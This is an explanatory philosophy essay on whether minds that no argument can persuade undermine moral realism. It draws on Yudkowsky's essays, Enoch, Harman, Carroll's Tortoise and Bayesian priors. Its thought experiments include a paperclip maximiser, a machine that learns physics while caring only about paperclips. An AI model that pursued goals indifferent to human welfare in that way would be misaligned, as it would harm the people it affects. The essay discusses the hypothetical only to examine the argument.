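# Does the existence of minds that cannot be persuaded threaten moral realism?

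## Moral realism and the argument from minds that cannot be persuaded

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. It is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could know. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of a survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. Of those who answered the question about moral realism, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards it, while 26.1% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, its denial. A smaller majority, 51.9%, favoured physicalism about the mind, roughly the view that minds are wholly physical.

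Some people think physicalism is a problem for moral realism. If minds are physical systems, then for any moral claim there could be a mind that would never accept it, however good the arguments, and they infer that moral claims are arbitrary. A related argument is that brains, upbringing and evolutionary history seem to explain people's moral beliefs without any appeal to moral truth.

### Realism and its rivals

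According to *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord 2013), moral realism holds that people who make moral claims, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, purport to report facts, and that at least some of those facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) says that only some accounts also require the facts to be independent of human thought. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls realism without this requirement minimal realism and realism with it robust realism. Robust realism is at stake here, because people who call morality arbitrary often mean that it depends on somebody's attitudes, which minimal realism allows.

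The same entry explains independence with a diamond. The diamond consists of carbon whatever people believe, and everyone could be wrong about what it is made of. Its price does depend on what people believe, because if everybody thought it was worth more than $1,000, it would be. Realists hold that the wrongness of torture is like the diamond's composition. They can grant that the wrongness depends on minds in one way, since torture involves somebody's pain, but they deny that anyone's approval or disapproval, including the torturer's, settles whether torture is wrong.

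Realists disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines naturalists as those who think moral facts are natural facts, the kind that scientific methods can investigate. The usual simplified example identifies goodness with pleasure. A similar account of wrongness might identify it with causing needless suffering, so that anyone who could detect the suffering and tell that it was needless would have detected the wrongness too.

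Non-naturalists hold that wrongness is a further, irreducible kind of fact. They can agree that torture is wrong because of the suffering, and even that everything which causes needless suffering is wrong, but they deny that the wrongness and the suffering are the same thing. Their best-known argument comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) and is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*. Whatever natural property someone offers as the definition of "good", a competent speaker can grant that a thing has it and still wonder whether the thing is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can grant that a man is a bachelor and wonder whether he is unmarried. Many naturalists reply that competent speakers could once wonder whether water was H2O, even though it was.

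In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) defends a non-naturalist view and points out that it requires only some perfectly objective, irreducible moral truths. One truth about torture would be enough, even if some other moral questions had no objective answer.

Anti-realists reject different parts of moral realism. Non-cognitivists think that "torturing for fun is wrong" does not state anything true or false. A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone, and he would treat the sentence about torture the same way. Later versions of this view are usually called expressivism. Error theorists think the sentence about torture makes a factual claim, as an atheist might think "God loves you" does, but that the claim is not true because nothing has the property of wrongness.

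Constructivists accept that the sentence is true and say that a certain standpoint makes it true. They might hold, for example, that torture is wrong because fully rational agents or impartial spectators would condemn it. Relativists hold that the sentence is true or false only relative to some set of standards, such as a community's, so it may be true when one speaker says it and false when another does. Relativists are usually anti-realists, because the standards usually come from people's attitudes. But a relativist can also be a realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of someone who thinks that different duties bind different castes and that this is an objective feature of the universe.

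When Bourget and Chalmers offered these more specific options and allowed more than one choice, 31.6% of respondents accepted or leaned toward naturalist realism, 26.6% non-naturalism, 20.8% constructivism, 10.6% expressivism and 5.3% error theory.

### From physical minds to arbitrary morals

On the physical picture, what a mind concludes depends on how it is built and what it encounters. When an argument persuades a woman, sound reaches her ear and neurons fire in a pattern shaped by earlier learning, ending in a state that amounts to agreement. A system with different internals could take in the same words and end in a different state, and nothing in the words could prevent this. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

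Whether minds are physical matters little here, because an immaterial soul that worked by rules could also have had different rules. This picture of the mind excludes a core of pure reason inside every mind that a good enough argument is bound to reach, whatever the rest of the mechanism does.

The main argument then has four steps:

1. Minds are physical systems.
2. So for any moral claim, there is a possible mind that no argument could persuade of it.
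3. If there is a possible mind that no argument could persuade of a claim, the claim is arbitrary.
4. So every moral claim is arbitrary.

Step 2 concerns mind design space, the set of all possible minds, of which human minds are a small part. It requires a single possible mind that rejects every argument for a claim. This mind need never exist, but a designer could create one by making denial of the claim a fixed feature. Step 2 is stronger than the statement that for every argument there is some possible mind that rejects it. The weaker statement is enough to show that no argument is universally compelling, meaning that every possible mind would accept it. But it leaves open the possibility that a mind which rejects one argument for a claim would be persuaded by another.

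Step 3 extends the argument from minds to morality, and one can accept step 2 without it, as Yudkowsky does. He describes the inference to arbitrariness as something that worries other people, and concludes that validity and objectivity must rest on something other than the power to convince every possible mind. The argument is related to older ones from actual moral disagreement, which run from Sextus Empiricus in antiquity to J. L. Mackie in the twentieth century, but it requires only a possible dissenter.

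The second argument concerns the causes of our own moral beliefs rather than other minds. Suppose that genes, childhood, culture and the present state of a person's brain completely explain why they believe that torturing for fun is wrong. Moral truth is not among these causes, so it seems that the person would have believed the same thing whether or not it was true. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right today, but its reading is no evidence of the temperature. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which appeals to the causes of a belief to show that the belief has lost its justification.

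Gilbert Harman gave a classic statement of the underlying point in *Ethics and observation* (1977). He argued that to explain why a physicist makes an observation, we have to assume something about the physical world as well as about the physicist. To explain why a person makes an immediate moral judgment, we seem to need only the ordinary facts of the scene and the person's moral sensibility. Whether the judgment is true appears irrelevant to the explanation. Harman saw this as a reason to take seriously nihilism, the doctrine that there are no moral facts, truths or knowledge. He distinguished an extreme nihilism, on which people should give up morality as an atheist gives up religion, from a moderate one, on which moral judgments express feelings or commands and people can go on making them.

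Naturalist and non-naturalist realists reject different steps of the second argument. A naturalist can deny that moral truth is missing from the causes of moral belief, since wrongness may be one of those causes under another description. A non-naturalist who thinks moral facts cause nothing has to accept that it is missing, and must instead deny that a belief can track only facts that help cause it.

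### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

A belief can be true without being justified, and it can be justified without persuading everyone who sees the evidence. A juror may see conclusive proof that a defendant is innocent and still not believe it, even though the belief would be both true and justified. In another trial, all the evidence may point to a man who did nothing, so no one in the courtroom is justified in believing that he is innocent. "Arbitrary" can mean untrue, unjustified or unpersuasive, and step 3 makes a different claim under each meaning.

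Suppose it means "not true". Step 3 is then the claim that if some possible mind would never accept that torturing for fun is wrong, it is not true that torturing for fun is wrong. This needs a premise connecting truth with agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes one from David Wiggins, that a truth "will under favourable circumstances command convergence". But step 3 lacks his condition that the circumstances be favourable. Enoch insists that realism is a thesis about what truths there are, and that it leaves open whether anyone's beliefs reflect them. He adds that moral facts nobody could ever reach would be little comfort to a realist.

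"Arbitrary" may instead mean "not justified". William Tolhurst published an argument of this kind in 1987, probably the closest in the academic literature to step 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that if your belief is justified, no one could match you in every respect that bears on knowledge and believe the opposite. But he thought that for any moral belief there could be such a person, with the same non-moral beliefs as you and equal skill in reasoning. He concluded that no moral belief, as realists understand moral beliefs, is justified. Tolhurst's dissenter reasons well, but a mind with a fixed "no" might not. He also assumes that one body of evidence cannot justify opposite beliefs, but 70.2% of the philosophers who answered Bourget and Chalmers's survey question on this accepted or leaned toward the view that two people with the same evidence can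 rationally disagree.

In everyday talk the word often means "dependent on attitudes", as when people fear that morality is a mere matter of opinion. On that reading, Step 3 would show that the wrongness of torture depends on attitudes, as the diamond's price does. That would refute robust realism. It would not make the claim that torture is wrong false or unknowable, since people know what diamonds cost. A constructivist could accept this conclusion.

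In the remaining sense, a moral claim is arbitrary if it gives some agents no reason to act on it. Sayre-McCord reports that many error theorists think that if an act really were wrong, everyone would have decisive reason not to do it, whatever their interests or concerns. On this reading, step 3 says that if no argument could persuade a certain mind that torture is wrong, its wrongness gives that mind no reason to stop. But having a reason is different from being motivated. A smoker who does not care about his health may still have a reason to quit, though philosophers dispute this. A moral claim could also be arbitrary in this sense and still be true, since torture could be wrong for everybody even if some agents had no reason to care.

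### Which minds count

Step 3 also changes with the kind of mind whose refusal counts. If any mind will do, the dissenter can be a device that answers "no" to one particular sentence and ignores all evidence. This makes step 2 easiest to establish but step 3 most demanding, because the device's "no" would be enough to defeat a moral claim.

A coherent agent has beliefs and preferences that are consistent with one another, and reasons from them without error. Its refusal to be persuaded is harder to dismiss as a malfunction. But the physical picture alone no longer establishes step 2, because someone has to show that an agent could approve of torture for fun and remain coherent when questioned about everything else it believes and wants.

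A substantively rational agent is coherent and also responds correctly to any reasons there are. If such an agent considered everything and still rejected the claim that torture is wrong, that would be a serious problem for a realist. The two sides dispute whether this could happen. If there is a decisive reason to believe that torture is wrong, a substantively rational agent who grasps it believes so by definition. If there is no such reason, the agent may not. Neither side can win by appealing to the definition, because it doesn't settle whether such a reason exists.

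The more we require of the dissenter, the more plausible step 3 becomes and the harder step 2 is to prove. Four meanings and three grades of agent give twelve versions of step 3, and the main argument is valid only if it uses the same version throughout. If we proved step 2 for any mind at all but defended step 3 only for coherent agents, the conclusion would not follow.

Eight cases test different parts of the two arguments.

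| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A mind built to reject any given argument | Step 2 for any mind, and whether step 3 holds when the dissenter may be ignoring the evidence |
| Minds that reject logic or expect the future to reverse the past | Whether step 3 would make logic and science arbitrary along with morality |
| The calculator and the burning cat | The second argument: whether a belief with complete physical causes can still answer to truth |
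| Humans raised like hive-bees | The second argument, with evolution as the cause of moral belief |
| The coherent Caligula, who reasons well and values cruelty | Steps 2 and 3 for coherent agents, and whether a moral claim gives such an agent any reason to act |
| The paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips | Step 3 where "arbitrary" means "gives no reason to act", and the gap between rejecting a moral claim and not caring about it |
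| Two communities that use "right" for different things | Step 2: whether the dissenter rejects the same claim that we accept |
| Southerners, philosophers and set theorists | Step 3 where "arbitrary" means "not true" or "not justified" and the dissenters are real people |

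## A mind built to reject any given argument

The easiest way to produce a mind that rejects a given argument is to design it to do so. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky gives two arguments that such a mind is possible, and the second is much better than the first. He was writing against people who expected any sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence to work out the true morality for itself and obey it.

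### Counting minds

The first argument comes from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), which Yudkowsky had published the day before. It covers only minds that a designer could specify in a trillion bits or less, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. There are roughly 2 to the trillionth power such specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim that all these minds accept a given argument has that many chances to be false, so at least one of them almost certainly does not accept it.

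The large number of possible minds would make it almost certain that at least one rejects the argument if each mind had an independent probability p of rejecting it. The probability that all N minds accept it would then be (1 − p)^N, which is practically zero for N this large, even if p is only one in 10^100. But minds are not independent trials, because a mind's design determines whether it accepts an argument, and designs may share features. If every mind had to have some feature that guaranteed acceptance, p would be zero and the number of minds wouldn't matter.

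Readers of the two posts raised this objection with counterexamples. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* pointed out that "all numbers are positive" has a trillion chances to fail among the numbers from one to a trillion, and never does. A reader of *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* cited the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever, so none of the trillion-bit minds can either, however many there are. The reader granted that this limit applies to everything and so reveals little about minds. He thought the counting argument worked only for a property set by a single bit of the specification. If one bit decided whether a mind accepted an argument, half the specifications would produce a mind that rejected it, but acceptance depends on far more of the design.

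Yudkowsky claimed only that mind design space contains a mind with almost any "logically consistent property". This rules out a program that solves the halting problem, since such a program would be a contradiction. But it also means that the number of possible minds is no evidence against a universally compelling argument. Anyone who believes in such an argument will deny that "a mind that understands this argument and rejects it" is a consistent description.

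### Flipping the output

The second argument uses a thought experiment instead of counting. Suppose a mind hears an argument, and its assent consists of a transistor outputting +3 volts at time T. Yudkowsky imagines a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. At time T, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind does not assent. Any component that reversed the voltage would have the same effect, and none of this violates the laws of physics.

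An argument that could persuade every mind would have to overcome the grey man. Yudkowsky compares this to a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the system, climbing out of nowhere and strangling the grey man. One reader asked how the two figures differ, and what would happen if the blue woman had a legitimate cause. She could have one if a designer installed a component that restored assent whenever anything interfered with it. But she would then be part of that system. A different system could lack her, and the argument could persuade every mind only if she were in all of them.

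Whether the construction works depends on what the transistor controls. If it only drives a loudspeaker, the copy still believes the conclusion and is lying when it denies it. To change the copy's belief, the grey man has to alter everything that assent would normally affect, including the copy's memories, later inferences and choices. If the copy answered "no" at time T to the claim that torturing for fun is wrong, but a week later condemned a torturer on exactly those grounds, we would doubt that it had ever rejected the claim. The grey man therefore has to reverse more than one voltage, but all these effects are physical, so a designer could reverse them too.

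Another reader questioned whether the altered system was a single mind. He imagined an upload of himself (a copy of his mind running on a computer) with a voice-recognition device attached. Whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue, the device resets the upload to the state it was in after being asked whether the sky is green. He said he would call the upload a mind and the device external to it. On this view, the grey man is also external, and he prevents a mind that agrees from saying so.

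If a man under a trapdoor makes the mind reject the argument, it seems right that removing him would release a mind that agrees. This is less convincing if the designer spreads the same disposition over millions of connections, because then there is no part anyone could remove to release the agreeing mind. Anyone who insists that it is still there needs to explain where it is.

### The ghost and the rock

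Yudkowsky thinks people look for this hidden mind because they picture a ghost in the machine. In *Ghosts in the Machine* he describes a novice programmer whose program printed a total before computing it. When someone told the programmer this couldn't work, he replied that the right solution was logical and the computer should put the instructions in the right order. He was treating the computer like an assistant who would read his instructions and see what he meant.

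When a designer programs an artificial intelligence, "the program is the AI". There is no separate mind inside to read the code and reject it as unreasonable, though people often imagine one. A designer can write a program that reviews its own code and objects to it, but the reviewing part is also part of the program, and its standards come from the program's design and history like everything else in it.

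The ghost would be a core of pure reason that recognised a good argument and overruled the machinery, however badly the rest of the mind worked. On the physical picture there is no such core, so nothing in a mind that contains the grey man could overrule him.

A related idea is that removing a mind's upbringing, its prejudices and finally all its assumptions would leave an impartial judge made of pure reason. Yudkowsky calls this judge an "ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness" and argues against the idea with an example from probability. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and wants to know the probability that the next ball will be red. Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of red balls drawn and two to the number of draws, gives 5/7. Another mind could follow the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7 because it started with a different belief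 about the barrel. For instance, if it was sure that the barrel originally held six balls of each colour and that nobody was putting them back, it would conclude that two of the seven remaining balls were red.

Neither mind could have reached an answer without some prior belief about the barrel. Some philosophers conclude that this way of reasoning is arbitrary, since it rests on assumptions that not every possible mind can be made to share. Yudkowsky replies that they are still hoping to convince the empty student, who does not exist. Removing every assumption from a mind also removes whatever takes it from one thought to the next, leaving a rock. In *Created Already In Motion* he explains that a mind which believes X, and believes that if X then Y, must also have a process that adds Y to its beliefs. A rock has no such process, and giving it more premises will not supply one.

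Every reasoner has to start somewhere, but this doesn't put a scientist on the same footing as a religious believer who relies entirely on faith. One reader objected that it does, since both are assuming something, but some starting points may still be better than others. Yudkowsky doesn't show in this post which ones are better, and a realist who thinks that ours are will need a reason that doesn't depend on every possible mind agreeing.

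### One argument or every argument

As Yudkowsky describes it, the grey man appears at a particular time to block a particular argument. This shows only that for each argument, some possible mind rejects it, but step 2 requires a single possible mind that rejects every argument for a claim.

A small change to the design closes the gap. The designer puts the trapdoor under whatever registers the belief that torturing for fun is wrong, and the grey man comes out whenever that belief is about to form, however the mind got there. The grey man doesn't need a list of arguments because he only has to recognise the conclusion.

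This is harder than it sounds, because a claim can appear in many forms. Suppose the grey man blocks the sentence "torturing for fun is wrong", but the mind then accepts a good argument that nobody should ever hurt people for amusement. It has now accepted the blocked claim in other words. So the grey man must recognise paraphrases, and also more general beliefs that imply the claim, such as the belief that all cruelty is wrong. If he blocks those as well, he ends up rewriting a large part of the mind's moral outlook. If he doesn't, the mind will believe that all cruelty is wrong while denying that torturing for fun is wrong.

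A cruder mind would never change any of its beliefs. It would resist every argument, but it would be hard to distinguish from an object with sentences written on it. Some philosophers hold that it only makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system that is reasonable most of the time. The mind with the trapdoor can meet that standard because it learns and reasons normally on every other subject, so it is enough for step 2 as long as any mind counts.

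### Whether the altered mind has considered the argument

The copy does everything the original does until time T, when the original assents. It takes in the premises and follows the steps, so in one sense it considers the argument as carefully as the original does, but this has no effect on its answer.

An examiner who has taken a bribe to fail a candidate may read her paper closely and see that every answer is correct, but he will fail her anyway. His mark is not evidence of the paper's quality, because he would have given the same mark to any paper she handed in. The copy would likewise have answered "no" to any argument, brilliant or feeble, so its refusal is no evidence that the claim is false, and it gives the rest of us no reason to think we are unjustified in believing it.

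Step 3 also fails here if "arbitrary" means "dependent on attitudes". A grey man could make a mind deny that diamonds consist of carbon, but that would not make their composition depend on anyone's attitudes. The case also doesn't show that the claim gives the copy no reason to act. The grey man has changed one of the copy's beliefs but may have left its desires unchanged. If the copy still hates causing pain, as the original does, even a philosopher who thinks all reasons depend on desires can say that the copy has a reason not to torture anyone.

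The copy isn't a coherent agent either, at least in the simple version. It accepts the premises and sees that they support the conclusion, but it denies the conclusion. A designer could make it coherent by changing the premises it accepts or the things it values, but it would then be a different sort of dissenter from one with a faulty transistor.

One reader objected that nobody holds the position Yudkowsky was attacking. We meet irrational minds every day, he wrote, and the view worth discussing is that some arguments would compel any sufficiently rational mind. Another replied that few people would say their arguments should convince absolutely anyone, but most behave as though they should. Yudkowsky did have a real target, since he mentions the novelist John C. Wright, who interrupted the climax of a trilogy for tens of pages to set out a morality that was supposed to persuade any AI.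 Still, the first reader is right that the possibility of a mind built to reject a given argument does not refute the view about sufficiently rational minds.

An anti-realist can make better use of the case by asking why we should trust the original mind's "yes" if the machinery explains both minds' answers. The copy says "no" because it contains a grey man, and the original says "yes" because it doesn't. Part of the reply is that the original's answer depends on the quality of the argument, since it would have rejected a worse one. That makes the original a better judge of arguments than the copy, but it doesn't show that the moral premises it starts from are true, and the debunking argument challenges those premises.

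### Persuasion and truth

Yudkowsky's remark that compulsion is a property of minds, not arguments, is about persuasion. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on who hears the argument. A realist can therefore accept everything he says about grey men and still hold that there is a sound argument against torturing for fun, even though some minds would ignore it.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who want a machine to behave well have to build it to do so and can't count on it to discover morality unaided. He doesn't conclude that morality is arbitrary. He explains what he thinks "right" means in later posts, and nothing in this one depends on that explanation.

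Enoch also separates persuasion from truth, but with a different argument. He considers the objection that we have a method for resolving scientific disagreements but not moral ones. Physicists who disagree about a theory usually agree on which experimental results would settle the matter. People who disagree about a moral question often have no such agreement, and some critics infer that there is no objective truth about the question.

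Enoch thinks the complaint could mean several things. If it means that we have no idea how to proceed, it is false. People facing a moral disagreement draw analogies, look for absurd consequences, make distinctions and imagine being on the other side. If it means that none of these methods is justified, the anti-realist needs an argument for that, and that argument, rather than the disagreement, would be what counts against realism. It might instead mean that the parties do not all accept the same method. Enoch doubts that physics is different in this respect, since some creationists reject the scientific method, and it would be cheating to count only the people who accept it. This version also assumes that disagreement, now about methods, is evidence against realism, which is what he is asking the anti-realist to show.

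The complaint might also mean that no method is guaranteed to convince the person who is wrong. This version is closest to the mind with the trapdoor, and Enoch accepts it. He considers reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they fit together, and finds it "highly implausible" that all moral disagreement would disappear if people used it carefully. But he denies that anything follows about moral truth. Reaching anti-realism would require the further premise that people cannot resist the moral truth when someone presents it by a justified method. He sees no reason to believe this unless one has already rejected realism.

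Enoch also doesn't think that the best explanation of why some people remain unconvinced is that there are no moral truths. They may be too stupid to follow the argument, have odd views about what counts as evidence, refuse to listen, or have an interest in not being persuaded. The grey man under the transistor would be another explanation of this kind, and it leaves less room for doubt than Enoch's because we know exactly why the copy disagrees.

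A realist might defend Enoch's missing premise by holding that moral truths are self-evident in a strong sense, so that anyone who understood one must believe it. That realist would have to say, awkwardly, that the altered mind had not really understood the moral truth it rejected. Enoch thinks realists can and should reject this sort of self-evidence. Wiggins's link between truth and convergence would not supply the premise either, since it holds only in favourable circumstances, and a device that reverses your conclusions makes the circumstances unfavourable.

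So the anti-realist needs a dissenter with nothing wrong with it, and Enoch next considers disagreement among perfectly rational people. He warns that much depends on what "rational" requires. If it requires only consistency, such dissenters are easy to find, but they are just as easy to find in physics and mathematics, where crazy views can also be consistent.

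## Minds that reject logic or expect the future to reverse the past

Some realists use the crazy but consistent views in physics and mathematics to argue against step 3, the claim that a view is arbitrary if some possible mind can never be persuaded of it. Minds could reject logic and science as stubbornly as they reject morality, so step 3 would make logic and science arbitrary too. Hardly anyone accepts that, so these realists conclude that step 3 is wrong.

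Philosophers call this kind of reply a companions-in-guilt argument. According to Luke Elson's 2021 review of *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, such arguments force the error theorist either to give up the other subject as well or to keep morality. They don't explain what makes moral claims true.

### The Tortoise

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise has Achilles write down part of a proof from Euclid. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

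- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant one more premise:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C and still doesn't accept Z. He has now granted everything required by modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Achilles insists that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise answers that this is another conditional, which he might also fail to see, so Achilles adds it to the list:

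- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D too, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles says that Logic would take him by the throat and force him to accept it, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down as E. Some months later they have reached a thousand and one steps.

Achilles is wrong to add C. A and B already guarantee Z, and C is only the statement that they do, so it can't strengthen the argument. It might have helped a listener who hadn't noticed the connection, but the Tortoise doesn't infer conclusions from premises. Inferring is something a mind has to do, and adding premises is no substitute for it.

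Yudkowsky thought a rock lacks this process. A reader of *Created Already In Motion* objected that the regress would start again, because a mind would need a second process to make it run the first, then a third, and so on. Yudkowsky replied that these processes carry out steps rather than state them. For example, a calculator adds two numbers without needing a rule that permits it to add.

He made the same point about action with an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind may believe that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and still do nothing. It will act only if it is built to send acts it labels "fuzzle" to whatever controls its movements. Telling it that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle won't help, just as adding premise C didn't help Achilles.

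The Tortoise doesn't contradict himself, since he never says that Z is false. But he isn't a coherent agent, because a coherent agent draws the conclusions that follow from its beliefs. The two sides of the triangle are still equal, even though no argument can persuade him of Z.

### Learning backwards

A mind can also follow the laws of probability perfectly and end up rejecting most of science. Such a mind revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule, which makes the new probability of each hypothesis proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the latest observation if the hypothesis is true. The rule doesn't determine the probabilities the mind starts with, which statisticians call its prior.

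After the four red balls and one white in the earlier example, Laplace's rule gave red a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. The rule follows from a prior on which every proportion of red balls is equally likely. This prior is Beta(1, 1), one of a family called beta priors. A mind with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior reasons as if it had already seen *a* red balls and *b* white ones, so after *R* red and *W* white draws it gives the next ball a probability of (*a* + *R*)/(*a* + *b* + *R* + *W*) of being red. A mind that starts with Beta(1, 11.5) gets (1 + 4)/(12.5 + 5) = 2/7. Both minds have applied Bayes's rule correctly to the same draws.

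The Beta(1, 11.5) mind isn't learning backwards, though. It began with a probability of only 0.08 for red, and the draws raised this to 0.29. If red balls keep coming, it will eventually agree with Laplace.

A mind that learns backwards expects red less the more often it sees red. This is sensible if, as in the earlier example, it knows that the barrel started with six balls of each colour. It is strange to reason like this about everything. A mind that did so could use Laplace's rule with the colours swapped, so that its probability for red is (W + 1)/(R + W + 2). After four reds and a white, this also gives 2/7.

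| Probability that the next ball is red | Before any draws | After 4 red, 1 white | After 40 red, 10 white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Beta(1, 11.5) | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Laplace's rule with the colours swapped | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Always 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The swapped rule is consistent with Bayes's rule. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007) shows how to turn any rule for predicting the next ball into a prior over whole sequences, by multiplying the predictions together. For four reds followed by a white, Laplace's rule gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 1/6 = 1/30, and the swapped rule gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/144. Once every sequence has a probability, the backward mind can apply Bayes's rule as faithfully as any other mind, by striking out the sequences that the draws have excluded and scaling up the probabilities of the rest.

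To keep favouring the swapped rule whatever it observes, the mind must start by giving every rival rule a probability of zero. Suppose it instead gave Laplace's rule a one in 10^100 chance of being the better guide, and then saw a hundred red balls in a row. Laplace's rule gave that run a probability of 1/101. The swapped rule gave it a probability of 1 divided by 101 factorial, which has 160 digits. The mind would now favour Laplace's rule by more than 10^57 to one.

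In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines asking minds that expect the future to reverse the past why they keep using a method that never seems to work. They answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their standards this is a strong defence, since a long record of failure is a reason to expect success. It has the same form as our defence of induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, when we say that induction has worked so far.

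Counter-induction could even succeed. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, considers a world in which 0 and 1 alternate for ever. A predictor that always bets against whichever has been more common, and bets on 0 when they are level, is right every time. But a thoroughgoing counter-inductor would have to treat this success as a reason to expect failure, so it can defend its method only while the method is failing.

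### A mind that never learns

The last row of the table comes from a mind that thinks a monkey filled the urn, choosing each ball independently with a 1/4 chance of picking red. In *Inductive Bias* (2007), another of Yudkowsky's posts, this mind sees three red balls in a row and still gives the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red, as it would after a thousand. This is the right answer if its belief about the monkey is true, because each ball's color then reveals nothing about the next. But if the belief is false, the mind will never find out by drawing balls.

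Schurz shows why it doesn't help the mind to drop the story and start again with no assumptions, treating all possibilities alike. The result depends on which possibilities are treated alike. With two draws there are four possible sequences: red-red, red-white, white-red and white-white. If each has a probability of 1/4, then after a red ball the chance of another is 1/2, the same as before, and the mind has learned nothing. If instead each possible number of red balls (none, one or two) has a probability of 1/3, then red-red gets 1/3, while red-white and white-red split 1/3 equally and get 1/6 each. After one red ball the chance of another is now 2/3, which agrees with Laplace's rule.

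Both methods treat the possibilities equally, but they differ in what counts as a possibility. Schurz thinks neither is objectively more natural. So if a mind that never learns is making an assumption, the rest of us are too.

### The age of the Earth

One of Yudkowsky's readers wrote in 2013 that it used to disturb him that some young-earth creationists, who think the Earth is only a few thousand years old, might not be persuaded by any evidence. Whether any human being is like that is an empirical question, but some possible mind certainly is. He could only shrug at this. He concluded that if such a mind doesn't make the age of the Earth a matter of opinion, minds that can't be persuaded of moral claims don't make morality a matter of opinion either.

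This works against step 3 if any possible mind can count as the dissenter and "arbitrary" means untrue, unjustified or dependent on attitudes. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, geologists are justified in thinking so, and its age doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Yet some possible mind would deny it forever, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general principle.

The comparison with geology doesn't show that morality resembles geology, because some other argument might still show that moral claims are matters of opinion. It is also less useful when "arbitrary" means "gives some agents no reason to act", because nobody expects the age of the Earth to give everyone a reason to do anything.

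### Sane, capable minds

Many readers thought this answer missed the point. Like the earlier critic of Yudkowsky's post, they took "universally compelling" to mean compelling to any sane, capable mind. They argued that there are universally compelling arguments in this sense for relativity and quantum mechanics, but perhaps none for kindness. A machine that wanted only paperclips might learn all of physics without coming to value life or beauty.

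The objection gets most of its force from the harm that minds can do to themselves by rejecting induction. Suppose a counter-inductor wants to live and has seen a hundred people die after drinking from a well. It will think the water is probably safe for the next person, so it may drink. One reader described a mind that didn't want to die, knew that a certain drink would kill it, and concluded that it should drink it. He said we needn't consider this mind for long because it would die. A cruel mind, however, can plan and predict as well as anyone, and its victims may be the only ones who suffer.

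Defenders of the comparison replied that if we call a mind insane because our argument doesn't move it, then the argument moves every sane mind by definition. One of them illustrated the problem with ice cream. By the same reasoning, a mind that doesn't find ice cream delicious must lack whatever property it takes to do so, and we can hardly call it a mind.

That is a good objection to some definitions of sanity, but others avoid it. Another reader proposed that a sane mind is one that tends to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. This definition doesn't mention modus ponens or induction. We think sane minds use both because we think both lead to the truth. Defining a capable mind as one that usually gets what it wants would also be independent of these rules.

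But neither definition gives the critics the contrast they want. If sanity means drawing true conclusions, we can't say whether a cruel mind is missing moral truths until we know whether there are any, and neither the critics nor the realist can assume the answer to that.

Success is a better test for their purposes, because it excludes minds that reject induction altogether without prejudging anything about morality. But it doesn't exclude a mind that reasons well about everything except the age of the Earth. A creationist can farm, trade and raise children successfully, and he may do better by keeping his belief if his job depends on it. So there may be no argument about the Earth's age that would persuade every capable mind. The Earth's age still isn't a matter of opinion, so the conclusion from 2013 holds under the new definition too.

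The critics could answer that this creationist would fail if he wanted to know how old the Earth is. That is true, but if there are moral truths, a cruel man who wanted to know what is right would fail in the same way. Still, giving up induction entirely would make almost any aim hopeless, while giving up morality would leave many aims achievable. If reasons depend on what an agent wants, practically every agent has a reason to use induction, but some may have no reason to be good. This supports step 3 if "arbitrary" means "gives some agents no reason to act", but not if it means "untrue", since a claim can be true without being useful to everyone who believes it.

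Academic versions of the argument often compare moral reasons with epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe things. Error theorists commonly object that moral reasons are supposed to be categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of what they want. But evidence also seems to give people categorical reasons for belief. If a jury has conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, a juror who would rather not know still has a reason to believe in the defendant's guilt. In a 2018 survey of the field, Cowie also considers versions that compare morality with prudence or mathematics.

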